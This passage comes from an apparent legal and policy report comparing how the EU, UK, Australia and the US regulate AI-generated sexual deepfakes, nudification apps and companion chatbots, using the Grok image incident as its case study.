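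The investigation shares a weakness with the Italian order against Replika, because data protection law deals only indirectly with whether an altered picture humiliated the person in it. Still, Rei-Anderson cites the investigation as a reason not to rush to extend the Online Safety Act. The case for waiting would be stronger if the privacy regulator could act as fast against xAI as the Italian authority did against Replika.

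Neither regulator acts for individual victims. In July 2026 Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the High Court to order xAI to stop Grok from making sexualised images of her and to build permanent safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, describes the claim as a test of an AI company's liability for its outputs. If Asato wins, the order would bind only xAI, but other people could rely on the court's reasoning without waiting for regulations.

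### The free-expression objection

Woodhouse records the complaint that the Act threatens free expression, privacy and data security. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, critics mainly worry that a platform risks far more by leaving illegal material up than by removing lawful material, an imbalance that vague duties make worse.

Ofcom replies that it "is not a censor". It judges whether a company has suitable systems and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. The Act also obliges companies to have regard to free expression and privacy, and Ofcom describes blocking a service as a significant step that it is unlikely to take routinely. This answers the charge that officials will choose what people may say, but companies still have an incentive to build systems that delete too much, even without any instruction from Ofcom. The 2022 change is probably the best protection for lawful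 speech between adults, but it also means Ofcom can do little about new harms that are not yet crimes.

The objection is weak for fake nudes of real people. Hardly anyone defends a right to make them, and a company that runs its own generator can refuse a request without deleting anybody's post. The objection is much stronger for private conversations. Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to prevent illegal content could lead chatbot companies to monitor what each user writes, including things that people would tell nobody else. If sites that host other people's AI models for download had to test every model for possible illegal uses, the cost might drive out small open projects but not the largest companies, which can afford the testing.

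## European Union: systemic-risk duties and a new ban on nudification tools

Like the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU) already had a general duty in force when people began using Grok to undress women and children. The duty applied to Grok on X, but it was unclear whether it applied to the separate app. The EU also had an AI law that listed banned practices, high-risk uses and transparency rules, but nudification tools were not among the banned practices. EU legislators added them in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

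### The duty to look for systemic risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, directly supervises these companies, including X.

Article 34 requires them to look for systemic risks, which it groups into four broad categories:

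- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

A company must do this every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and Article 42 sets out what it must report.

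The four categories are much wider than the British list of priority offences. Ofcom may be able to do little about large numbers of fake bikini pictures, but the Commission can treat them as a risk of gender-based violence even if no single picture is illegal. However, the DSA does not specify how much harm makes a risk systemic or how much a platform must do about it. Article 35 lists some possible measures, including prominent labels on deepfakes.

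### The Commission's case on Grok

The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom. It had already asked X for information about the chatbot, according to the longer announcement that IT-Online reprinted. In the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the questions about Grok are whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building it into the platform, including the spread of sexual fakes and child abuse material, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching the Grok features. If the Commission proves these failures, X will have infringed Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

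The evidence on risk assessment looks bad for X. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, which Article 34 also covers. X could object that Grok is a separate product, but Article 34 would still apply on this reading.

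The standalone Grok app does not appear to be part of the case. The Commission's announcement refers only to Grok's functions within X, which is the designated platform. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' material and spreads it to the public, so an app that returns each picture only to the person who asked for it does not qualify. On Vergnolle's reading of "related systems", X might still have to assess the risks that the app creates for its platform, but the Commission has not decided this.

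The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission could impose interim measures if X did not change its service significantly, or accept commitments from the company. X had already restricted Grok, which probably made an emergency order harder to justify. Vergnolle also describes intense US government pressure to relax DSA enforcement, so the breadth of the duty may not be the only reason for the delay.

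### How long DSA cases take

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: several duties, including risk management and transparency | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency rules |
| TikTok: a rewards feature in its Lite app | April 2024 | TikTok agreed in August 2024 to withdraw the feature from the EU |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach on 3 December 2026 |
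| X: Grok | 26 January 2026 | No decision |

X's fine was the first under the DSA, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). The Commission took almost two years to impose it, and fined X for its misleading blue ticks, its incomplete archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. X broke relatively specific duties, not the open-ended risk duty, so the case fits the prediction that regulators can enforce precise rules sooner than broad standards. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

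The Meta case is a better test of the risk duty. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission alleges that Meta failed to assess scammers' tactics, including advertisements in which AI-made versions of public figures claim to have profited from an investment. The Commission could act without a specific EU law on investment deepfakes. But the preliminary finding took about 31 months, and Meta can still reply before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

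As in the Grok case, the Commission alleged that TikTok had launched a risky feature without assessing it first. The feature rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission feared it would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended it within days and permanently withdrew it in under four months. The duty can therefore work quickly when a company would rather drop a feature than defend it.

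### Elections under the same duty

Harm to elections is one of the Article 34 risk categories, so the EU could make platforms deal with election deepfakes without a separate statute. In spring 2024, before the European Parliament elections, the Commission published guidelines on how very large platforms should reduce these risks before, during and after a vote. The guidelines recommend labelling AI-generated content, limiting the spread of deceptive posts and setting up teams for each election. Platforms may choose other measures but should be able to show that these work equally well.

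The duty avoids most of the gaps in American election laws. It applies at any time and to content that doesn't depict a candidate, so it covers a doctored video of ballot counting or a synthetic newsreader who gives the wrong polling date. It also covers sound recordings. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The Texas offence, which is limited to video, would not have covered it. The DSA's risk duties had applied to the largest platforms for about a month, but the recording still spread, which shows that a duty to reduce risk does not guarantee that a platform will catch a particular fake in the last two days of a campaign.

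The Commission's best-known election case did not depend on deepfakes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after allegations of covert campaigning on TikTok. Eleven days later, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including the manipulation of its recommendation system. A narrow deepfake law would not have covered this, because a real video can mislead voters when somebody secretly pays to promote it. LexisNexis notes that the older case against X also concerns information manipulation.

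The AI Act adds little on elections so far. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence how people vote, but a general image generator is not intended for that. The duties for listed systems will not apply until December 2027.

### Why the AI Act did not ban nudification tools

The AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates AI mainly by use. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Another list covers high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing, where companies must manage risks and keep records. The transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

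Before 2026, the EU treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited it (Euronews, 2026). Within the AI Act, only the transparency rules applied to nudification apps. The high-risk list mostly concerns institutions that make decisions about people, and the original bans on manipulation protect the person whose behaviour the system distorts, not the person in a picture. The transparency rules require labels, which help victims as little as they do under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

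The gap was predictable. In September 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make nude images of more than twenty local girls, and the case made news across Europe. Three months later, negotiators agreed on the AI Act without banning such apps. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, but the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", mainly delayed and simplified existing rules and did not include a ban on nudification. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the Parliament added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

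The ban moved much faster than a new law normally would. The Grok incident had made the subject urgent, the amending bill was already in progress, and legislators were hurrying to finish it before the high-risk rules took effect in August. Negotiators agreed on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that rights groups criticised the package for its delays and lack of an impact assessment. The ban began to apply about eleven months after the first reports about Grok.

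### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two prohibited practices to Article 5. The first covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The second covers systems that produce realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The conditions depend on who is involved.

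| Person or company | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a tool made for this purpose | When it puts the tool on the EU market |
| Provider of a general tool | When such output is foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical changes, and adequate safeguards are missing |
| Business or other organisation using a tool | When it uses the tool to make such material |
| Private individual using a tool for personal reasons | Not covered, because the AI Act does not treat this person as a "deployer" |

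The definition of intimate parts includes the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The regulation's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal these parts, and gives clothes try-on apps as an example of a lawful use. Atelier could therefore continue its main business, but it would need to stop users from putting colleagues in transparent lingerie. Most of the Grok pictures made with "put her in a bikini" would fall outside the ban, even though they helped prompt it. The DSA could still cover them on X.

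The fake must also show an identifiable person realistically. That excludes cartoons, but a realistic body in an absurd setting still counts. Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's digital rights, objects that requiring an identifiable person sets a higher threshold for protection, according to ComplexDiscovery. Someone who crops out the face might claim the ban doesn't apply, though a tattoo or a caption could still identify the person shown.

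The ban on tools made for nudification still allows people to consent to fakes of themselves. According to the preamble, providers of such tools should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, which a box ticked by the user hardly provides.

### A duty to design safeguards

For general tools, the ban works as a design duty. It defines the harm narrowly, but the provider must decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", as it would under a duty of care. The preamble suggests cleaning training data, training models to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The standard should therefore become stricter as filters improve, without another amendment.

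Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A filter that worked at launch is no defence if users have since found an easy way around it.

Grok would probably have failed this test in December 2025. Users could repeatedly get the images with short prompts and no technical changes, and xAI would have had to explain why its safeguards did not stop them. But the ban does not apply to conduct before 2 December 2026, so the Commission can't use it to punish the original incident.

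Minnesota's law makes a company liable for a nudified image even if its safeguards were good, and the British tool offence may not cover general chatbots. The EU text avoids both problems. It covers general tools, but a single image that gets past a good filter should not make the whole product illegal. However, companies have less certainty about what they must do. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they could read the final guidelines. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an account of the March position, describes a simpler exemption for any system with effective safety measures.

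The American law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) already treats the ban as a rule about product design, advising companies that make image, video and audio models to prioritise training-data filters, classifiers and content moderation. This is some evidence that the ban may change products before anyone pays a fine, although companies may not follow the advice.

Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system. Someone who publishes a model file adapted for nudification, without an app around it, might argue that the ban does not apply. The preamble mentions open-source releases, but only to say that corrective measures should take the method of release into account. By contrast, the British offence on child abuse image-generators expressly includes electronic files.

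The ban on child abuse material has the same structure. Its preamble allows testers to check whether a system produces such material if national law gives them a defence, so a company's freedom to test may differ between member states. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, reports that EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in June 2026 to update the criminal law on child abuse. The new rules would cover AI-made material and systems designed or adapted to make it, but they still need formal adoption.

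### The first days of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, and that the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid undressing a real person, the investigators uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected the picture for its content, eight started to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

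The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the picture did not show an identifiable person. But the sites could not easily have known that, so they would probably have accepted a photograph of a real woman too. Mantzarlis suggests protected testing with real images that people donate. One day is also too short to judge enforcement, and some sites may close or block European users once authorities contact them.

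Enforcement will be hardest against these small sites. National authorities are responsible for most of them, but only eight member states had designated their authorities by the June vote, according to ComplexDiscovery. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. A site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, and an anonymous operator abroad may not pay it.

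On the day the ban began, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies are easier to find than the operators, and the sites depend on them for visitors. The ban also makes the risk assessment simpler, because an app store can hardly call an app acceptable once selling it in the EU is illegal. The narrow law and the general duty support each other, much as the British creation offence will extend platforms' duties.

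Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban or only the will to enforce the DSA. The question is fair for Grok on X, since the Commission already had the power to act there. The argument for relying on the DSA is less convincing for Grok's standalone app and for dedicated nudification sites, which are too small for the DSA's heaviest duties.

Some gaps remain even if authorities enforce both laws well. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That category is broad, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which link to AI tools beside a politician's portrait or biography. A page that only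 links to a tool does not obviously provide or use an AI system, so the ban may not cover it. The researchers also note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing an image, whereas British and American law now set a 48-hour deadline.

### The users and the 2024 directive

The man in the Atelier example would probably not break the AI Act, because he made the picture for personal reasons. The EU relies on criminal law for people like him. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, gives member states until 14 June 2027 to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. It covers making and then publishing material in which a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It also covers threats, made to coerce someone, to publish such material. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

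The directive does not require states to criminalise making a fake and keeping it, so he would still avoid prosecution unless his own country went further, as South Korea and the UK have done. Its clause on fakes also mentions sexual activity but not nudity, so a fake of a woman standing naked may fall outside it. Prosecutors could try the separate clause on images of intimate parts, but a defendant could argue that it covers only real images. These limits were visible in the text in May 2024, and member states can correct them when they write their own laws.

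### Data protection and overlapping regulators

As in the United Kingdom, data protection law applies both to Grok on X and to the separate app. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X's European company, opened an investigation into the sexualised images. In October 2025, before the ban existed, Italy's Garante, which had blocked Replika, ordered the operator of the nudification app Clothoff to stop processing Italian users' data. But the GDPR, like the AI Act, exempts purely personal activity, so it can restrain the company more easily than the individual user.

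One company may now face cases under three EU laws for the same images. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, has exclusive power over AI built into very large platforms. It also supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Grok probably qualifies on both grounds, so the AI Office could apply the ban to the standalone app as well as to Grok on X.

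To prevent double punishment, the 2026 regulation directs authorities to take account of each other's fines. It also allows the Commission to use information from a DSA investigation to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. If Grok still produces banned images, the AI Office may therefore have to ask X and xAI again for documents that the Commission already holds.

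## Australia: safety expectations, industry codes and a proposed duty of care

In the European Union, one company may have to answer to several regulators over the same images, while Australia gives most of this work to a single official, the eSafety Commissioner. The commissioner's office was created in 2015 and at first dealt mainly with the bullying of children. The Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022, gives the commissioner powers over individual images, companies' systems and sections of the industry. On 25 November 2026 Parliament added a general duty of care, which will replace part of this structure in about a year.

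| Layer | Who must comply | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based abuse scheme | People who post images; platforms and hosts that receive a notice | Intimate images, real or altered, posted without consent | Removal within 24 hours; civil penalties |
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | Social media, messaging services, and other websites and apps | Safety in general, including generative AI since 2024 | Companies must answer the commissioner's questions, but the expectations do not bind them |
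| Industry codes and standards | Eight sections of the online industry | Two classes of material, such as child abuse imagery and pornography | Penalties of up to A$49.5 million |
| Criminal Code, since September 2024 | Anyone who sends the material | Sexual material of adults, real or AI-made, without consent | Up to six years in prison, or seven in aggravated cases |

### Removing images and penalising the people who post them

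The image-based abuse scheme began in 2018, and the 2021 Act took it over. The Act's definition of an intimate image covers images showing a person's genital or anal area, "whether bare or covered by underwear", or a woman's breasts, where a reasonable person would expect privacy. Altered images also count, so the lingerie picture in the Atelier example would probably qualify. A bikini picture is harder to fit within the definition.

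After a complaint, the commissioner can order the platform, the host or the person who posted the image to remove it. The victim does not have to sue or find out who posted it. But the ban covers only posting an image or threatening to post one, so it would not apply to the man in the Atelier example, who kept the picture to himself.

The first court penalty for deepfakes under the scheme came almost two years after the case began. Anthony Rotondo had posted fakes of well-known Australian women on a deepfake pornography site. He told the commissioner that a removal notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The commissioner took him to the Federal Court in October 2023, and that December the court fined him A$25,000 for contempt. In September 2025 it ordered him to pay a further A$343,500 and costs. The scheme can therefore lead to a substantial penalty, but only against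 someone the regulator can identify and bring before a court.

### What the 2024 offence adds

The criminal offence took effect on 3 September 2024. It covers using a phone or internet service to send sexual material that shows, or appears to show, an adult, if the sender knows that the person does not consent or is reckless about whether they do. The older federal offence covered "private" sexual material, a term that did not clearly include fabricated images.

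Sending a fake is enough for the Australian offence, so it covers one that a man emails only to his former girlfriend's employer, which the American TAKE IT DOWN Act may not cover. The Australian offence also covers a "sexual pose", which might include some bikini pictures that show no intimate body part.

The maximum sentence rises from six years to seven if the sender also made or altered the material. It also rises to seven if courts have already imposed three civil penalties on the sender for this kind of conduct, which links the criminal offence to the civil scheme. The commissioner can get a picture taken down without proving a crime, and police can pursue someone a fine would not stop.

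Making a fake intimate image and keeping it is not a federal offence, partly because the Constitution gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications but no general power over crime. State law has to fill the gap. Victoria, for example, already makes it an offence to produce an intimate image without consent.

### How the codes came to cover AI

The codes depend on Australia's system for classifying films and publications. Class 1 is material that the classifiers would refuse or restrict most heavily, including child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist material. Class 2 is mostly legal material for adults, such as pornography. Industry bodies draft a code for each section of the industry, and the commissioner registers it if it adequately protects the community. If a code does not, the commissioner can write a binding standard instead.

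This arrangement allowed an unusually quick response to generative AI, without any action by Parliament. In mid-2023 the industry submitted a code for search engines just as Microsoft and Google were adding chatbots to theirs. The commissioner declined to register it because it did not deal with what those chatbots might generate. The industry rewrote the code, and the commissioner registered the new version in September 2023. It took effect in March 2024.

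The commissioner rejected two other drafts and replaced them with standards that have applied since December 2024. One covers "designated internet services", a category that includes most websites and apps outside the other industry sections. The standard sets specific duties for generative AI services that could produce high-impact material and for sites that distribute AI models. An image generator falls within this category even if it returns each picture only to the person who asked for it. Many such apps fall outside the main duties of the UK's Online Safety Act.

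In September 2025 the commissioner used the standard to issue a formal warning to a British company behind some of the most widely used nudification services, which had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The commissioner found that the company had failed to prevent its tools from being used to make child abuse material, and pointed to features marketed for undressing schoolgirls. The company paid no fine, but it withdrew three services from Australia in November, less than three months after the warning, compared with almost two years for the Rotondo judgment.

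The legal basis of that warning also shows the limit of the codes. Lack of consent alone does not make a fake nude of an adult class 1 material. Adults benefited from the warning because the same service also endangered children. If the company had reliably blocked pictures of children and kept children off its sites, the commissioner would have had a much weaker case, even if customers were still making fake nudes of their colleagues.

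The commissioner published a warning about companion chatbots in February 2025 and registered further codes that September on material unsuitable for children. Since 9 March 2026, these codes have required chatbot providers to keep children away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm, including through age checks, which California's law does not require.

In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the regulator sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. It issued the notices under the Basic Online Safety Expectations. A company that ignores such a notice can face daily penalties, but it cannot be penalised for failing to meet the expectations themselves. In 2023 the regulator imposed a fine of A$610,500 on X for inadequate answers about child abuse material.

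The new codes cover a chatbot that describes sex or methods of self-harm to a 14-year-old. They do not clearly cover one that tells him every night that it loves him and that nobody else understands him, because the codes apply to classes of material and affection is not one of them. The commissioner could cover a new product by approving a new code, but only Parliament could add a new kind of harm.

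### The response to Grok

In early January 2026 the commissioner's office said reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks. It assessed the reports about adults under the image-based abuse scheme and asked X about its safeguards. The pictures of children it had reviewed did not meet the threshold for class 1 child abuse material, so it issued no removal notices for them.

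Several reports is very few compared with the estimated three million sexualised images worldwide. Many of the women shown probably did not know that the images existed or that they could complain. A scheme that begins with a victim's report can deal well with a single image, but it provides little information about what a generator is producing at scale.

The commissioner already had a standard for AI generators, whereas Ofcom had none for the standalone Grok app. But its classes of material were a poor fit for what users were making. Pictures of children in swimwear fell below the class 1 threshold, and many of the pictures of adults probably fell outside the definition of an intimate image. X restricted Grok on 14 January after pressure from several countries, so it is hard to say how much the Australian questions contributed.

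### From the review to the duty of care

An independent review of the 2021 Act, led by the former consumer regulator Delia Rickard, recommended a digital duty of care. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review concluded that the framework had not kept pace with changes online. The notices deal with harm after it has happened, the expectations are not binding, and the codes depend on classes designed for films and magazines. Nothing in the framework required companies to look for dangers not already listed.

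The government committed to a duty of care in November 2024, before it published the review. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the minister wanted services to keep identifying risks as their products changed, so that they could not "set and forget". She gave no date for a bill and specified no penalty.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The government commits itself to a duty of care |
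| November 2025 to January 2026 | First consultation |
| 14 April 2026 | The government responds to the review |
| May 2026 | Issues paper |
| 8 to 22 September 2026 | Consultation on a draft bill |
| 28 October 2026 | The House of Representatives passes the bill with 23 amendments |
| 20 November 2026 | A Senate committee reports |
| 25 November 2026 | Parliament passes the bill |
| About late 2027 | The duty takes effect |

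Turning the promised duty of care into law takes two years, compared with the few months it took to rewrite the search engine code. Three years will have passed by the time the duty applies. Anika Wells, the communications minister, saw it as a way to cover what narrower laws leave out. Asked in *National Press Club address Q&A* about harms that the ban on social media accounts for under-16s did not address, she said the duty "captures all the 'what-abouts' of this law".

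### What the duty requires

The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) required anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Britain's 1974 workplace safety law uses the same test, but the draft also required companies to weigh the effect on users' privacy. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes a different phrase from the later bill, "take appropriate action", which gives companies even less guidance on how much is enough.

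Under the draft, a provider must assess its risks in writing every year and before any change that could create new ones. It must record how well it expects each safeguard to work and its evidence for that, and give the assessment to the commissioner within 30 days of a request. If the draft had been in force in 2025, the commissioner could have asked X for its assessment of Grok's image editing and treated the lack of one as a breach.

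The duty covers social media, messaging, websites, app stores and search engines. The draft also named services that let users generate material with AI and share it through one of these other services. An app without a sharing button would probably still count as a designated internet service, as it does under the 2024 standard, even if a company argued that it fell outside that clause. The Atelier app is therefore much more likely to fall under a duty in Australia than in Britain.

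The bill defines the harms more tightly. A safe online environment protects everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct and protects children from a wider range, and the bill lists both. The draft came eight months after the Grok incident, but its list for adults, which included child abuse, threats, terrorism and the encouragement of suicide, did not mention fake nudes of adults. The bill that went to Parliament added them. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) names deepfake nudes and "revenge porn" among the bill's listed harms.

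The draft also let the minister add harms by regulation. The opposition objected that this gave a politician too much power, and the government removed the provision. According to The Point, adding a harm to the adults' list now requires an amendment to the Act, while the children's list still ends with a catch-all for anything else that may cause serious harm. For adults, the general duty is therefore limited to a closed list. If a new AI product harms adults in a way the list does not describe, Australia will again have to wait for Parliament, as it did with the codes.

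Election deepfakes, which already exist, may fall outside Australia's proposed duty of care. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the obligation to assess risks could in theory extend to any kind of risk, but finds little sign that the duty would in practice cover risks to democracy or electoral integrity, because "a safe online environment" has such a narrow meaning. The EU's Digital Services Act explicitly mentions elections.

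The list can grow while a bill is still in Parliament, as it did with chatbots. The House accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, quotes the amendment as applying only if the chatbot also encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it "in place of human relationships". Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots. The amendment fills the gap that the March codes left. However, a company can argue that its character is friendly without replacing human relationships, and the clause does not protect lonely adults.

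### Nudification tools and the right to sue

The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban* reported that Wells had promised action against deepfake abuse apps in September 2025, around the time of the warning to the British company. The September 2026 draft let the commissioner order an app store or search engine to remove a nudification app, links to it or its advertising within 24 hours. This applied to apps designed or used mainly to generate fake nude material.

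This would work against dedicated apps whose operators are out of reach. It would not have applied to Grok, which has many other uses, or to a clothes app with a lingerie loophole. The draft also put no obligation on the developer. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes a power to remove nudify content as well as apps, so the final law may go somewhat further.

The government lacked a Senate majority and needed the Greens' support, and the Greens obtained two large changes. The maximum penalty rose from A$109 million (about $72 million) to that sum or 5% of global revenue. Individuals and groups can also sue a platform that breaches its duty. According to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), an external complaints body will offer a faster route than suing.

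According to Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, the original duty of care framework had no dedicated right to compensation. A claimant will probably still have to prove that the breach caused the harm, which will be hardest for families like those in the American chatbot cases.

### The objections and the repeal pledge

Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argue for rules "narrowly targeted to demonstrable harms" in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They say that broad definitions complicate compliance, that the commissioner's powers threaten encryption, and that a right to sue invites frivolous cases. The US ambassador made a similar complaint about vaguely defined harms and predicted that platforms would censor lawful speech,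 according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because the bill's lists of harms are fairly specific, at least for adults. The bill also excludes journalism, entertainment, academic research and public health material, and the minister says that low-risk sites such as a café's will fall outside it. It is much vaguer about what a company must do about a listed harm, and here replacing codes with a duty has a serious drawback. The draft repealed the codes and standards on the day the duty began. In their place it let the commissioner set requirements for risk assessments and publish guidelines, which only "assist" companies. The standard that drove three nudification services out of Australia would be repealed, and the commissioner would have to show that a company's precautions were inadequate under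 a test no court has yet applied.

Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, which may come only months after the duty starts. The codes will have ended by then, so unless the new government restored them, repeal would leave AI generators and companion chatbots with fewer binding rules than they have now.

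## American general duties: Colorado's AI Act, children's design codes and the Kids Online Safety Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Two years later, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that mainly requires notices and explanations. Other American attempts to impose a general duty have also had setbacks. A court blocked California's rule that online services must assess risks to children, California's governor vetoed a duty of care for the largest AI models, and the House of Representatives removed a duty of care from a federal bill on children's safety.

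### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The steps it required were general, but they addressed only "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. It did not deal with images or conversations, so it would have done nothing about Grok's images. It also excluded most chatbots that only give information or recommendations, if the company's policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

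Developers, who build or substantially modify a system, had to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination in its intended uses. Deployers, the businesses that use such a system, owed a similar duty. If a hotel chain in Denver bought software that ranked job applicants and marked down anyone with a gap in their work history, women who had taken time off to raise children would be at a disadvantage. The developer would have had to give the chain documents on the training data, known limitations and bias tests. The chain would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the tool every year and tell applicants about it beforehand. It would also have had to give those the tool rejected the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. If the chain discovered that the tool had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney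 general.

A company that met these specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. In Kaplow's terms, the presumption settled much of the law's content before companies acted rather than afterwards, as Ofcom's codes do in Britain. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it followed a recognised risk-management framework. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

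The presumption depended partly on rules that the attorney general had still not adopted in final form in April 2026, two months before the duty was due to begin. Companies therefore could not yet know everything they would need to do to qualify for it.

### From signature to repeal

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law, with duties from 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session delays the duties to 30 June 2026 |
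| October 2025 | Polis appoints a working group |
| March 2026 | The group publishes a replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues to block the 2024 law |
| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department asks to join the suit |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement is due to take effect |

When Polis signed the law, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators tried twice without success, and that several competing bills failed in 2025 before the legislature agreed on a delay.

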